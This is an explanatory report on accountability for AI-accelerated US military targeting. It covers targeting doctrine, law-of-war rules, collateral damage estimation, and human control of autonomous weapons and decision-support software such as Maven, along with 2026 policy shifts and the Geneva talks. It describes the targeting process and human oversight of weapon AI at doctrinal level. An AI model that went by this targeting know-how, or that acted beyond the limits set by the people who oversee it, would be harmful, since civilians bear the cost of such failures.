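# Accountability for Military Targeting Decisions Made at High Speed

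## How a military target is chosen and who approves it

Targeting is the work of choosing what to attack in a war, deciding how to attack it and checking the result. Armed forces divide this work among large staffs that include intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and launch crews. One officer, the approving commander, holds the formal authority to order the attack. Militaries call the whole sequence, from finding a possible target to assessing the result of the attack, the kill chain.

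Software now does much of the searching and ranking, which has raised the tempo (the number of targets a force handles per hour or day). Working out who should answer for a strike that goes wrong, such as the US strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, starts with knowing who normally does what. The American procedure is unusually well documented, chiefly in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a manual that US commanders must follow in all but exceptional circumstances.

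### The three legal rules

Every attack must satisfy three rules of the law of war. Under the rule of distinction, an attacker may aim only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying or capturing it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. (The United States also counts objects that merely sustain an enemy's war effort, a reading that many lawyers elsewhere reject.) Because the definition depends on current circumstances, an object's status can change. In an example from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a school becomes a military objective when enemy troops take up position in it. It may stop being one when they leave, so a target file can become wrong even if nobody changes it.

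Proportionality applies once the target itself is lawful. The attacker may not go ahead if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. There is no formula for weighing one against the other. Both are forecasts, so a lawyer reviewing a strike asks what the commander could reasonably have expected beforehand and does not judge proportionality by the number of deaths alone.

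Feasible precautions are the steps an attacker must take, where practicable, to verify a target and spare civilians, such as checking what a building is, using a smaller bomb, attacking at a quieter hour, or calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction the US military has since replaced, bases its definition on the information reasonably available to the people planning and ordering the attack, and on all the circumstances, both military and humanitarian. Much of the argument about speed concerns this definition. A staff with three minutes per target will find fewer checks practicable than a staff with a day. This leaves open whether a force may justify making fewer checks by citing a shortage of time that it created itself.

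An attacker's treaty obligations depend on its country. All states have joined the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, but these mainly protect the wounded, prisoners and civilians in enemy hands, and contain little on how to pick targets. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, has detailed articles on all three rules. It binds more than 170 states, including every NATO member except the United States and Turkey. About 120 states have joined the Rome Statute of 1998, which set up the International Criminal Court to try individuals for war crimes and other grave crimes.

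The United States and Iran signed both the Protocol and the Statute but ratified neither, so they are not parties to either treaty. American forces still have to obey the three rules under customary international law, which consists of rules that states follow out of a sense of legal obligation and binds countries whether or not they have joined a treaty. The United States accepts the three rules in its manuals but disputes some of the Protocol's wording. Not being a party does limit enforcement, because the International Criminal Court can ordinarily try only crimes committed on a member's territory or by a member's national. The court would therefore have jurisdiction over an American strike in Iran only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council referred the case.

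### Target lists and no-strike lists

One hypothetical target is an ammunition depot on an army base, with a clinic for soldiers' families nearby. Another is a truck carrying a missile launcher.

Deliberate targeting covers targets that planners can examine in advance and put on a list, such as a depot that has stood in the same place for years. Dynamic targeting covers targets that forces find, or that move, during an operation, such as a truck that appears on a road one morning and may be gone within the hour. The same law applies to both. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also ask for equally rigorous intelligence for each, though they accept that staff may know a dynamic target in less detail at the time of the strike.

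For the depot, an intelligence analyst opens an electronic folder recording where it is, what it does and why it matters to the enemy. Two checks can follow. In vetting, the intelligence agencies examine whether the evidence is accurate and the building really is a depot. In validation, a board of staff officers checks that attacking it would be lawful and would fit the commander's orders. Vetting is optional in US doctrine, and the commander requests it for targets that seem to run a high risk of mistaken identity or that civilians may also use. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argue that vetting every target would overwhelm the agencies and leave too little attention for the risky ones. That is reasonable, but nobody will request vetting for a wrongly labelled building that looks ordinary to everyone. An unfavourable answer from the agencies also doesn't stop an attack. They tell the commander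 how much doubt there is, and the commander makes the decision and bears the risk.

A validated target goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted target list if limits apply, such as a ban on using cluster munitions against it. The air, land, sea and special operations commands then nominate targets from these lists for a coming period, often a day. The joint force commander, who runs the whole operation, approves a ranked version or delegates that approval to a subordinate. Whoever approves the attack on the depot may well be approving a long list of targets at the same time. If an attack is likely to cause more civilian harm than the regional command's limits allow, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

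The no-strike list records places that forces must not attack. Civilian schools are among its core categories, along with medical facilities, dams, refugee camps and religious sites. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2015 instruction, the regional command kept the list in a national intelligence database, where each entry had coordinates and a code for its function. Analysts had to map a protected building inside a military base, such as the clinic near the depot, as a separate facility, and assume it was serving its protected purpose unless someone confirmed otherwise. Only the regional commander or a designated representative could take a place off the list, with exceptions for urgent targets and for troops under fire. Staff also had to check every target against the latest version of the list before an attack.

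All this works only for places that somebody has entered correctly in the list. An unlisted school has the same legal protection, but checking the list will not reveal it.

### From find to assess

Once an operation is under way, US forces work through six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The US Army also uses a four-step version (decide, detect, deliver and assess), as the Modern War Institute describes. The six steps mostly confirm earlier decisions about the depot but make up the whole process for the truck.

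In the find step, an intelligence analyst decides what a detection is. The depot is already in the files, but the truck first appears as a shape on a drone's video or as a radar return. The analyst can pass it on for immediate action, send it to the slower deliberate process, keep looking, or discard it. If it turns out to be protected, it goes on the no-strike list.

Fixing a target means confirming its identity and exact position. For the depot, a certified imagery analyst measures its coordinates in three dimensions so that a guided weapon can hit a chosen point on the roof. For the truck, staff use sensors to confirm that it is a launcher and not a fuel tanker, and they estimate how long it will stay exposed, which determines how much time they have for the rest of the process.

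Tracking means keeping watch on the target. If the drone loses the truck behind a hill, the team has to go back to fixing its location and perhaps to finding it. The depot can't move, but its use can change, so somebody has to keep checking whether it still holds ammunition.

Most of the judgement falls in the step called "target". Operations staff validate the truck against the commander's guidance, the law and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when force is allowed. A targeting officer selects a weapon and works out the effect, and an analyst estimates the harm to civilians nearby. The lawyer, whom US forces call a judge advocate, advises on the law but does not approve the strike. The approving commander, or an officer to whom the commander has delegated the decision, does that. Different people may have done these jobs over weeks for the depot, leaving written records,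 while for the truck they may work side by side and finish in minutes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also allow for a single aircraft to find, identify and attack a target with much shorter coordination and approval.

The launch crew then attacks the target. A ship's crew firing a cruise missile at the depot works from coordinates and will probably never see the building, while a drone crew can watch the truck until impact and may notice a bus pulling alongside. Staff must keep checking the target's identity during the attack in case something changes the decision.

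In the last step, analysts assess whether the weapon hit, what it damaged and whether to strike again. A fuller assessment later should also cover harm to civilians.

### Estimating the harm to civilians

A collateral damage estimate is a forecast of the harm an attack would do to people and things other than the target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2015 method for making the estimate is based on five questions. Has someone positively identified the target? Is there anything protected within range of the weapon's effects? Could a different weapon or method avoid the harm? If not, how many civilians will the attack probably kill or injure? Would those casualties be excessive for the advantage expected, or does the decision belong with a higher commander?

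An analyst estimates the risk of collateral damage in up to five levels. At the early levels, the analyst looks up a hazard radius for the weapon and draws it around the aimpoint or the outline of the target. If nothing protected lies inside, the estimate is "low" and the analyst stops. If something does, the estimate is "high" and the analyst moves to the next level, which sets tighter conditions on how the crew may use the weapon.

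Suppose, with invented numbers, that the clinic stands 80 metres from the aimpoint and the bomb's radius is 120 metres, so the result is high. At level four the crew must set a guided bomb's fuze to burst underground or inside the depot, which contains the fragments. If that cuts the radius to 60 metres, the clinic is outside it and the result is low. If the clinic were still inside, the analyst would go on to level five and estimate casualties from tables of how many people such buildings usually hold by day and by night.

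Commanders used to compare the estimated number of civilian casualties with a fixed limit called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. If the estimate exceeded the limit, the strike needed approval from a higher level. The US military removed the value from its doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch objected that without a number, or something like it, nothing forces commanders to discuss what level of harm is acceptable. The Defense Department answered that its estimates are rigorous and that it routinely updates its method.

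The estimate leaves out passers-by whose presence nobody can predict, weapons that malfunction, and secondary explosions, such as those at an ammunition depot. Its imagery could be up to 90 days old, or 180 if the force commander granted a waiver because intelligence showed no sign of change. In dynamic targeting, a forward observer or an aircrew may make a quick spoken estimate, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff call a degraded mode with more risk.

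According to a footnote in the same instruction, most incidents of collateral damage come from misidentifying the target. The hazard radius is used to estimate harm to people near the target. If a building identified as a depot is in fact a school, the analyst can apply the radius correctly and still report a low estimate that leaves out everyone inside.

### Software that advises and weapons that select

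A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets for a person to approve, for example by marking a truck on an officer's screen. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. For example, someone might send a drone to patrol a valley and dive on any launcher it detects.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, compares the two kinds of system. Autonomous weapons operate only while forces are carrying out an attack, whereas decision-support systems can be used at nearly every stage, from drawing up target lists to assessing damage. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack unless something intervenes, but a decision-support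 system that makes the same mistake causes harm only if a person believes it and acts. This human step protects civilians only if the person has the time and information to disagree. People also tend to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it, which researchers call automation bias.

The same system can also belong to either category, depending on its setting. The US Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator orders each shot, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires by itself.

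The Maven Smart System, built by the American software company Palantir, is decision-support software and the US military's main system for targeting and command. It began as an image-recognition project, and commands across the force now use it. The system combines satellite pictures, drone video, radar and other sensor data, intelligence reports and the positions of friendly units on one map. Image-recognition models mark objects that look like vehicles, aircraft or buildings of interest. A user can open a mark, see the material behind it, nominate the object as a target and move it through the stages of approval on a shared board. The software can also suggest which available aircraft or battery might attack the target, but a person still has to approve the strike.

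Commanders argue that AI tools help them handle large volumes of information and targets. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, retired General Joseph Votel, who led US forces in the Middle East from 2016 to 2019, recalled that his staff often left information unused because they had too few analysts. The same article quotes a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, that US forces used AI in the war with Iran to deploy over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. That averages about one target every three minutes, but staff could have spent longer on each one because many people work in parallel and may have prepared fixed sites as targets long before.

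### Four meanings of accountability

People who demand accountability for a strike may want any of four things. Suppose the bomb meant for the depot lands on the clinic.

After a strike, the commander may have to explain to superiors what happened and why, and the government may have to explain it to its legislature and the public. This duty applies even if the strike was lawful and no one has been found at fault.

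An armed force can discipline its members for carelessness or a breach of procedure even when they have committed no crime. It can reprimand an officer, remove a commander or end a career.

Someone may be criminally liable for a targeting decision, but a court must establish what that person did and usually what they knew or intended.

A state that breaks international law owes reparation, and a state can also choose to pay victims without admitting wrongdoing. In principle, a company that supplied faulty software might have to pay too, though in practice that is much harder to achieve.

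One attack can lead to some forms of accountability and not others. In October 2015 the crew of a US aircraft mistook a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a Taliban-held building and attacked it, killing 42 people. The US military published a redacted version of its investigation, took administrative or disciplinary action against 16 service members and made condolence payments to families, but brought no criminal charges.

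## Deciding in advance which decisions a person must make

Investigators looking into a bad strike want to know who decided that the building was a lawful target, who accepted the risk to civilians and who could have called off the attack. They will struggle to establish this if the force never settled those points. Before operations begin, a commander's staff therefore needs to go through the kill chain and write down which decisions a person must make, who will make them, what that person must see first, and what happens if no answer comes in time. The last item is easy to forget, but depending on the arrangement, silence means that the target escapes or that the weapon fires.

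### Starting, stopping or setting limits

Officers and diplomats often speak of a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. These are not agreed legal categories, as Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) points out, and how much control a person actually has depends on the system's design, how a force uses it and whether anyone can step in before an attack. Describing what the person does is clearer than using these labels.

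Suppose that software has marked the truck carrying the missile launcher. If a person has to start each action, nobody fires until an officer has examined the evidence and approved the attack. When the officer is busy or the radio link fails, the truck gets away. Delay therefore leads to a missed target instead of a mistaken attack, and a person has considered each strike individually. But the staff time required grows with every target. At five minutes each (an invented figure), 200 targets would take an officer nearly 17 hours. Drone warfare in Ukraine needs even more labour. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reports that it takes three to six people for one small drone to hit a target, including a pilot and a commander who decides on the attack. The commander who approves the strike is accountable for it, and the analysts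 are accountable for the information they supplied. This arrangement assumes that people with the power to refuse do catch mistakes, which a later section examines.

Alternatively, the system can attack without waiting for approval, while a person watches and can stop it. The strongest case for this is defence against incoming missiles, which may leave a crew only seconds to respond. The automatic modes of Patriot and of Aegis, an air-defence system on US warships, work this way. The operator must watch without a break and can veto an attack only in the short time before the system fires. If a battery fires at 40 incoming objects in two minutes, the operator has three seconds for each on average. Breaking Defense (2023) cites a 2003 incident in which automatic air defence killed friendly pilots. The commander who switched on such a mode answers for using it in those conditions. The operator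 shares the responsibility only if they had a real chance to stop the shot, which may not be possible in three seconds.

The last option is for a person to set limits beforehand, such as an area, a period of hours and a type of target, and then leave the weapon to work within them. This still works when the enemy jams the radio link, which is the main reason armies at war want it. It takes almost no time during the attack, but it moves a great deal of work to the days before, because somebody has to find out who else might be in the area and how the weapon behaves there. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) quotes Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, on that burden. He could imagine AI determining which targets to hit, but said people would first need confidence that it would deliver violence "only where we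 intend it to be delivered." Responsibility falls mainly on the commander who set the limits and on the officials who accepted the weapon into service, since no operator considered the individual target.

A strike in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July 2026 falls between these arrangements. Russian operators reportedly directed a drone towards a petrol station, and its onboard AI then picked the object to hit, apparently the propane tanks. Three civilians died. A person still chose the petrol station, so identifying who is responsible for attacking it is no harder than with an ordinary drone. It would be much harder if the operators had given the drone a description of a fuel tank and a whole district to search.

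A force can require a person to make some decisions in an attack and leave others to software. It might require a person to confirm what a targeted truck is and accept the risk to a nearby bus, but let software choose the aircraft. An official who promises "a human in the loop" therefore reveals little without specifying which decisions the human makes.

### Judgment and control

Two phrases dominate the argument over how much human involvement is enough. The American one comes from the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. The directive requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

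"Appropriate" doesn't specify how much judgment is required. The glossary defines words as ordinary as "operator" and "failure" but not this one. The plural "levels" allows the amount to vary, so a ship's missile defence can involve less judgment at the moment of firing than a drone over a town. That is sensible, because any single amount would either outlaw missile defence or demand very little of everyone else. But an investigator can't show a breach from the phrase alone, and needs another document that specifies what was appropriate for that weapon in that setting.

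"Judgment" requires a person to think about the use of force, but they can do so well before the attack, since officials reviewing a weapon's design consider how people will plan with it as well as how they will fire it. The duty also concerns design: weapons must allow judgment. A commander who has the chance to think but neglects to do so violates a separate provision, which requires appropriate care and compliance with the law of war. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office in charge of the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) and other reporters that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon.

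Campaigners and many states that want a treaty use the phrase "meaningful human control", which no treaty defines. "Meaningful" is meant to exclude token involvement, such as an officer who presses "approve" with no information and no real chance to refuse. "Control" is a stricter standard than "judgment". A commander who thinks hard before releasing a weapon that nobody can recall has exercised judgment, but can hardly claim to control the weapon for the next six hours unless there are tight limits on where and when it can operate. Still, "meaningful" is no more precise than "appropriate", and two governments could agree to the phrase while meaning different things by it.

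In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to specify what "meaningful human control" requires by setting two conditions. The first, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. If those people would want to spare a truck with children on board, the system has to behave differently when children are on board. The second, "tracing", requires that an outcome be traceable to at least one person, in the design or use of the system, who is in a position to understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

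If a database still lists a school as a depot, an officer who reads the entry and approves a strike has exercised judgment, and a lawyer could argue that this satisfies the American standard. Tracking fails because nothing in the arrangement would have changed the outcome in response to the fact that the building is a school. Tracing may also fail if the officer does not know how old the data are and the engineers who do know are unaware that anyone uses the data to approve strikes. On this account, having a person approve each strike is therefore not enough for meaningful control.

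The conditions have weaknesses as a rule for armies. Every human staff misses some facts, and the two philosophers don't say how responsive a system has to be. A force could also meet the tracing condition on paper by training one officer and naming that officer responsible for everything. The conditions work better as questions for a planner than as a test for a court. Parts of the directive already resemble tracing. The military services must certify that operators know the weapon, and relevant personnel must be able to audit and explain its technology and data. Less of the directive resembles tracking, although it does require the weapon to stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator for further input.

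### The senior review and the software it misses

The Pentagon applies its standard mainly by having senior officials review autonomous weapons, including those that a person monitors and can stop. A weapon that attacks only what an operator has selected is "semi-autonomous". The selection has to be specific. An operator can select a particular formation of tanks, but if the instruction is to attack any tank of a certain model, the weapon selects the targets.

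Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. In the first review, they examine the design and plans to check that the weapon leaves room for human judgment, will stay within its intended time and area, and accounts for risks to people and objects other than the target. In the second, they look for demonstrations, including tests in realistic conditions, as well as trained operators, a way to notice when the environment or the data change, and a completed weapons review (the legal check described in a later section). If the algorithms, the mission or the intended targets change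 substantially, the weapon must go through the process again from the beginning.

For a weapon that works within preset limits, this review does much of what an approving commander would otherwise do, and it leaves a record of who accepted the risk. But supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden attack are exempt if they fire only at equipment, not people. This exemption covers the usual work of Patriot and Aegis. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need", which the directive does not define.

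Decision-support software is mostly exempt from the review. The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems. Even if lawyers treat targeting software as part of a weapon, finding targets, ranking them and pointing them out to an operator count as semi-autonomous functions as long as the operator decides what to attack, and semi-autonomous weapons need no senior review. The rationale is that a person must act on the recommendation before an attack happens, but no senior official has to ask under this procedure whether that person could realistically refuse. Three of the most senior people in the Pentagon must therefore review a new drone that picks its own targets, but not software that recommends a thousand targets a day to a tired staff.

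CSIS argues that the Pentagon reads its own definition too narrowly. The test is whether something can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and software that directs a fleet of drones could meet it just as a single drone could. CSIS therefore proposes defining an autonomous weapon as any "agent" with that ability, whether it sits inside a munition or commands one. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers updating the existing definitions. The CSIS proposal would close a loophole that will soon matter, but it would not cover the Maven Smart System as US officials describe its use, because a person still approves each strike. CSIS wants the United States to field more autonomy soon, so the proposal is not a call for restraint.

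### The American changes of 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting manual without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained the text and reported on it in June. The public can still read only the 2018 edition, which is the source for most of the procedure described in the previous section.

The manual's new chapter on the future describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person starting each action, and predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also raises the possibility that the speed of future wars will require "completely autonomous systems". These are forecasts and do not authorize anyone to use such a system now. The word "actions" is also loose, since it covers both turning a drone's camera and launching a missile. But the direction is clear enough that, for the decisions affected, an action that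 now needs a commander's approval would go ahead unless the commander stopped it in time.

The same manual holds commanders responsible for "the priorities, effects, and timing" of attacks in their area, and for compliance with the law of war and the rules of engagement, whatever automated tool they use. It warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

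A commander who remains responsible for a strike that software began must answer to superiors for it, but whether blaming the commander would be fair depends on what he or she could have known and prevented. A commander who accepts this arrangement would be wise to get written confirmation of the software's limits, the time allowed for a veto, and the name of the person monitoring the software.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security, was signed by President Trump on 5 June. It gave the defense secretary 90 days to issue an updated Directive 3000.09 and required yearly reviews after that. The update must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum also deals with suppliers, including contract terms that a later section covers.

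In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Horowitz welcomed the memorandum's emphasis on a human chain of command, with commanders responsible for appropriate use, and called this consistent with the Biden-era memorandum that this one replaced. He doubted whether people would trust this White House to carry it out. The operative paragraph is narrower than his praise suggests. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for "these obligations", and the obligations listed just before concern censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and the civil liberties of Americans. It does not mention distinction, proportionality or civilians abroad. Commanders still owe those duties under the law of war, but someone seeking accountability for a mistaken strike would get little help from this text.

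The memorandum also requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. A system that starts attacks while a person watches could meet that definition.

The 90 days ran out on 3 September. The Washington Post had found no new directive by the end of that month, according to the Russian-language outlet RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»* ("Death by a thousand cuts"), and as of early December 2026 the 2023 version still appears to be the latest one available to the public. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) said in March that a January Pentagon memo had "apparently" removed the human-judgment requirement. That seems wrong or at least premature, because in June both AP and Bloomberg described the requirement as current policy.

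Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, which will use these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials want the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and plan to send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January. If the revised directive stays unpublished, outsiders will not know which decisions that commander must leave to a person.

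### The talks in Geneva

International rules could set a minimum list of decisions a person must make, which no single government could quietly shorten. The main forum for negotiating them is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one member can block an agreement.

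Government experts met in Geneva until 4 September 2026 to finish a non-binding draft on lethal autonomous weapons. On the last day, in about 15 hours of closed talks, American and Russian diplomats secured the removal of a provision that a person must check targets chosen by AI before a strike. References to "predictable" and "reliable" operation and a clause on ethical considerations were also removed. This account comes from three people who spoke to The Washington Post. RTVI and the Ukrainian outlet Главком, in *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, relayed it. The State Department, the Russian foreign ministry and the UN did not reply to the newspaper. Le Poidevin of Reuters separately reported on 4 September that the two countries had proposed late changes and deletions, and that delegates were arguing over a section on human judgment and control, which supports the outline of the account.

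The deleted provision matters because existing law contains no exact equivalent. The duty to take feasible precautions includes verifying a target, but it is less strict when time is short and does not require a person to do the verifying. Taken literally, the provision would have required a person to check each target, however little time there was. It would also have ruled out weapons that choose targets on their own, which helps to explain why states developing them objected.

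The United States argues that the law of war already governs these weapons and that guidelines would serve better than a treaty. Russia, India and Turkey take the same side. A State Department spokesperson also told Breaking Defense in 2023 that states differ so much over what they mean by an autonomous weapon that negotiations on a binding text were likely to fail, and that they would do better to clarify how existing law applies. The concern has some merit, since a careless definition could cover missile defences that have protected ships for decades. But disagreement over definitions is also normal at the start of a treaty negotiation, and by September 2026 states had agreed on basic elements of a definition.

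Brazil, Ireland, several African states and others answer that general law leaves too much open and that only binding safeguards will secure meaningful human control. Human Rights Watch adds that because autonomous weapons are opaque and unpredictable, it would be difficult to hold an individual operator or developer responsible for what they do. That argument is strongest against weapons allowed to operate within wide limits for long periods. When a commander uses a well-tested weapon in a small area of open sea for ten minutes, the responsible person is easy to identify.

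The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that regulates autonomous weapons according to risk, banning those that are unpredictable or directly target people and restricting the rest, Anews reports. Since 2021 it has proposed limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on use near civilians, along with human supervision that allows someone to intervene in time. Most of these are limits a careful commander would set beforehand, and the treaty would make them law. Some object that powerful states would ignore a treaty. ICRC adviser Richard Lennane replies that treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines have changed how armies fight, according to Главком.

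In November the convention's members held a review conference, which could have opened treaty negotiations. A proposal for a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, an account sympathetic to the treaty's backers, Løvold (2026) describes how the text changed. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, it was still an agreement to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia refused both phrases, and by half past three the delegates had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and dropped the prohibitions and restrictions. The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) lists the United States and Israel alongside Russia as opponents of binding commitments.

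The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said the path to a binding treaty remained open. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Løvold thinks the process gives Russia and the United States a veto, though the consensus rule would also have given them one if the mandate had said "negotiate". The majority's main loss was failing to secure agreement that the instrument should prohibit something.

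Supporters of a treaty could pursue it through the UN General Assembly, where no single country can block a vote. In October, 163 states in one of the Assembly's committees backed a resolution calling for negotiations. But a treaty made this way would bind only the states that joined it, and the governments most likely to stay out are among those building the weapons.

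## Buying and updating targeting software at commercial speed

Rules about who must approve a strike assume that the approver knows what the software can do and where it tends to fail. The traditional way of buying military equipment partly supported that assumption. For a new radar, officials wrote a specification, a contractor built the radar, testers checked it against the specification, and an official signed to accept it. Crews then used much the same version for years. If the radar later mistook an airliner for a bomber, investigators could check whether the specification covered airliners, whether the radar met the specification, and who had accepted the radar.

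Defence officials now get targeting software to troops using methods borrowed from commercial technology firms. A supplier releases an early version, changes it often and learns from users what is wrong with it. There are sound reasons for these practices, usually that slow programmes deliver obsolete tools, but each removes something an investigator would look for after a bad strike, such as a fixed specification, a signature or a known version.

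### Project Maven, from drone video to targeting

Project Maven began because the US military had more drone video than people to watch it. Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, founded it in April 2017 with a memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He wrote that the Pentagon had to "do much more, and move much faster" with AI. The team's first task was to supply software that detected and labelled objects in video from the campaign against Islamic State. It had to connect this software to existing military systems in "90-day sprints", the software industry's term for short, fixed periods of work that each end in something usable. According to a 2017 article on the website of the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), the immediate focus was 38 classes of object.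 The team aimed to have its algorithms in a war zone by the end of 2017.

Google was an early supplier but chose not to renew its contract after more than 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest. Palantir then built the map-based interface that became the Maven Smart System. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book about the project, explained that the AI itself comes from other companies, including Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. So if a truck is mislabeled on Palantir's screen, the fault may lie in another firm's model.

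After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States used these tools to find Russian equipment. It passed the locations to Ukraine as "points of interest" rather than "targets", because it did not want to count as a direct participant in the war. In one case Manson describes, Ukrainian forces received a location and, 18 minutes later, hit what the Americans had identified as a mobile missile launcher. By the end of March 2026, Maven had more than 25,000 accounts across every US combatant command. The Pentagon planned to make it a "program of record", with steady funding from Congress, by the end of September. NATO signed a contract for its own version in March 2025 and said the purchase had taken six months from when it first stated its requirements.

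Maven gained users and functions while it was in use. An approval given when the software sorted video for analysts is therefore little help in judging whether it was fit to rank targets for a commander nine years later.

### The case for speed

Congress asked the Defense Innovation Board, outside advisers to the defense secretary, to study why the Pentagon managed software so poorly. The resulting report, *Software Is Never Done* (McQuade, Murray and colleagues, 2019), makes the fullest case for the commercial approach. Most Pentagon software projects at the time spent years settling requirements and choosing a contractor before anyone built anything. By the time users received the product, their needs and the enemy's tactics had often changed. The board concluded that "speed and cycle time are the most important metrics" for managing software.

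The board thought software could be developed quickly without sacrificing safety. It argued that working quickly makes a team focus on the functions that matter, that users who get software sooner find its faults sooner, and that software that isn't updated becomes easier to attack. It wanted the Pentagon to replace rigid lists of requirements with lists of desired features and to let one service rely on another's security approval. It also wanted the Pentagon to build shared infrastructure on which teams could field a first version within six months and improve it every three months.

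Trae Stephens, one of the six board members behind the study, had co-founded Anduril, which sells defence technology developed in this way. That is a reason to read the recommendations with some care, but the diagnosis did not depend on him. The board pointed out that a task force led by the computer scientist Fred Brooks had said much the same in 1987.

The Defense Innovation Board also made an exception that later enthusiasts tend to leave out. In a companion guide to software metrics, it wrote that software built into specialized hardware, such as a ship's radar, needs extensive formal analysis and testing before deployment for safety and "target discrimination". Maven falls outside this category because it runs on ordinary computers, although telling one target from another is a large part of what it does. Sorting software by the machine it runs on makes sense for engineering, but people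 in a wrongly identified building face the same danger whether the mistake came from a ship's radar or a data centre.

The Department of Defense's *Operation of the Software Acquisition Pathway* (2020) turned much of the board's advice into procedure. Programmes on this pathway must show that their software works for operational use within a year of first committing money to it, and must deliver new capabilities at least once a year after that. They skip the usual joint process for setting requirements, and even very expensive ones are exempt from the rules for major programmes. They report data to the Pentagon's acquisition office twice a year, but those data "will not be used for program oversight". That promise was presumably meant to encourage honest reporting, but it also means that the office can learn of a troubled programme from these data without having to act on it.

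### Early versions and constant updates

Suppose a command wants software that identifies trucks carrying missile launchers. A traditional specification might require it to find nine launchers in ten and to mislabel no more than one ordinary truck in a hundred (both numbers are invented). On the software pathway, the command approves a shorter statement of needs, and the supplier produces a "minimum viable product", a basic version for users to try. If that version is not good enough to use in operations, the team works towards a minimum viable capability release, which Defense Acquisition University's *Software Acquisition* says delivers "initial warfighting capabilities".

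Testing an early version is a good way to discover that the written requirements are wrong. For example, analysts may already be able to spot launchers but lose them when a truck drives under trees. The danger is that people change the aim to match what the software can already do. Manson gives an example from Maven's early years. The military hoped that algorithms would distinguish men, women and children in drone video, where the telling detail can be as small as three pixels. Microsoft found this too difficult and reduced the task to "people and vehicles". The software could not tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a grocery basket, as experienced human screeners could. Manson stresses that the models have improved since.

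Under a fixed specification, a supplier that backed this far away from a requirement would need an official to waive it in writing, and that official would have to explain the decision if someone later died because of it. In a project that revises its aims as it goes, the same change can pass as an engineering choice, without the supplier breaking a promise or any officer accepting a specific risk.

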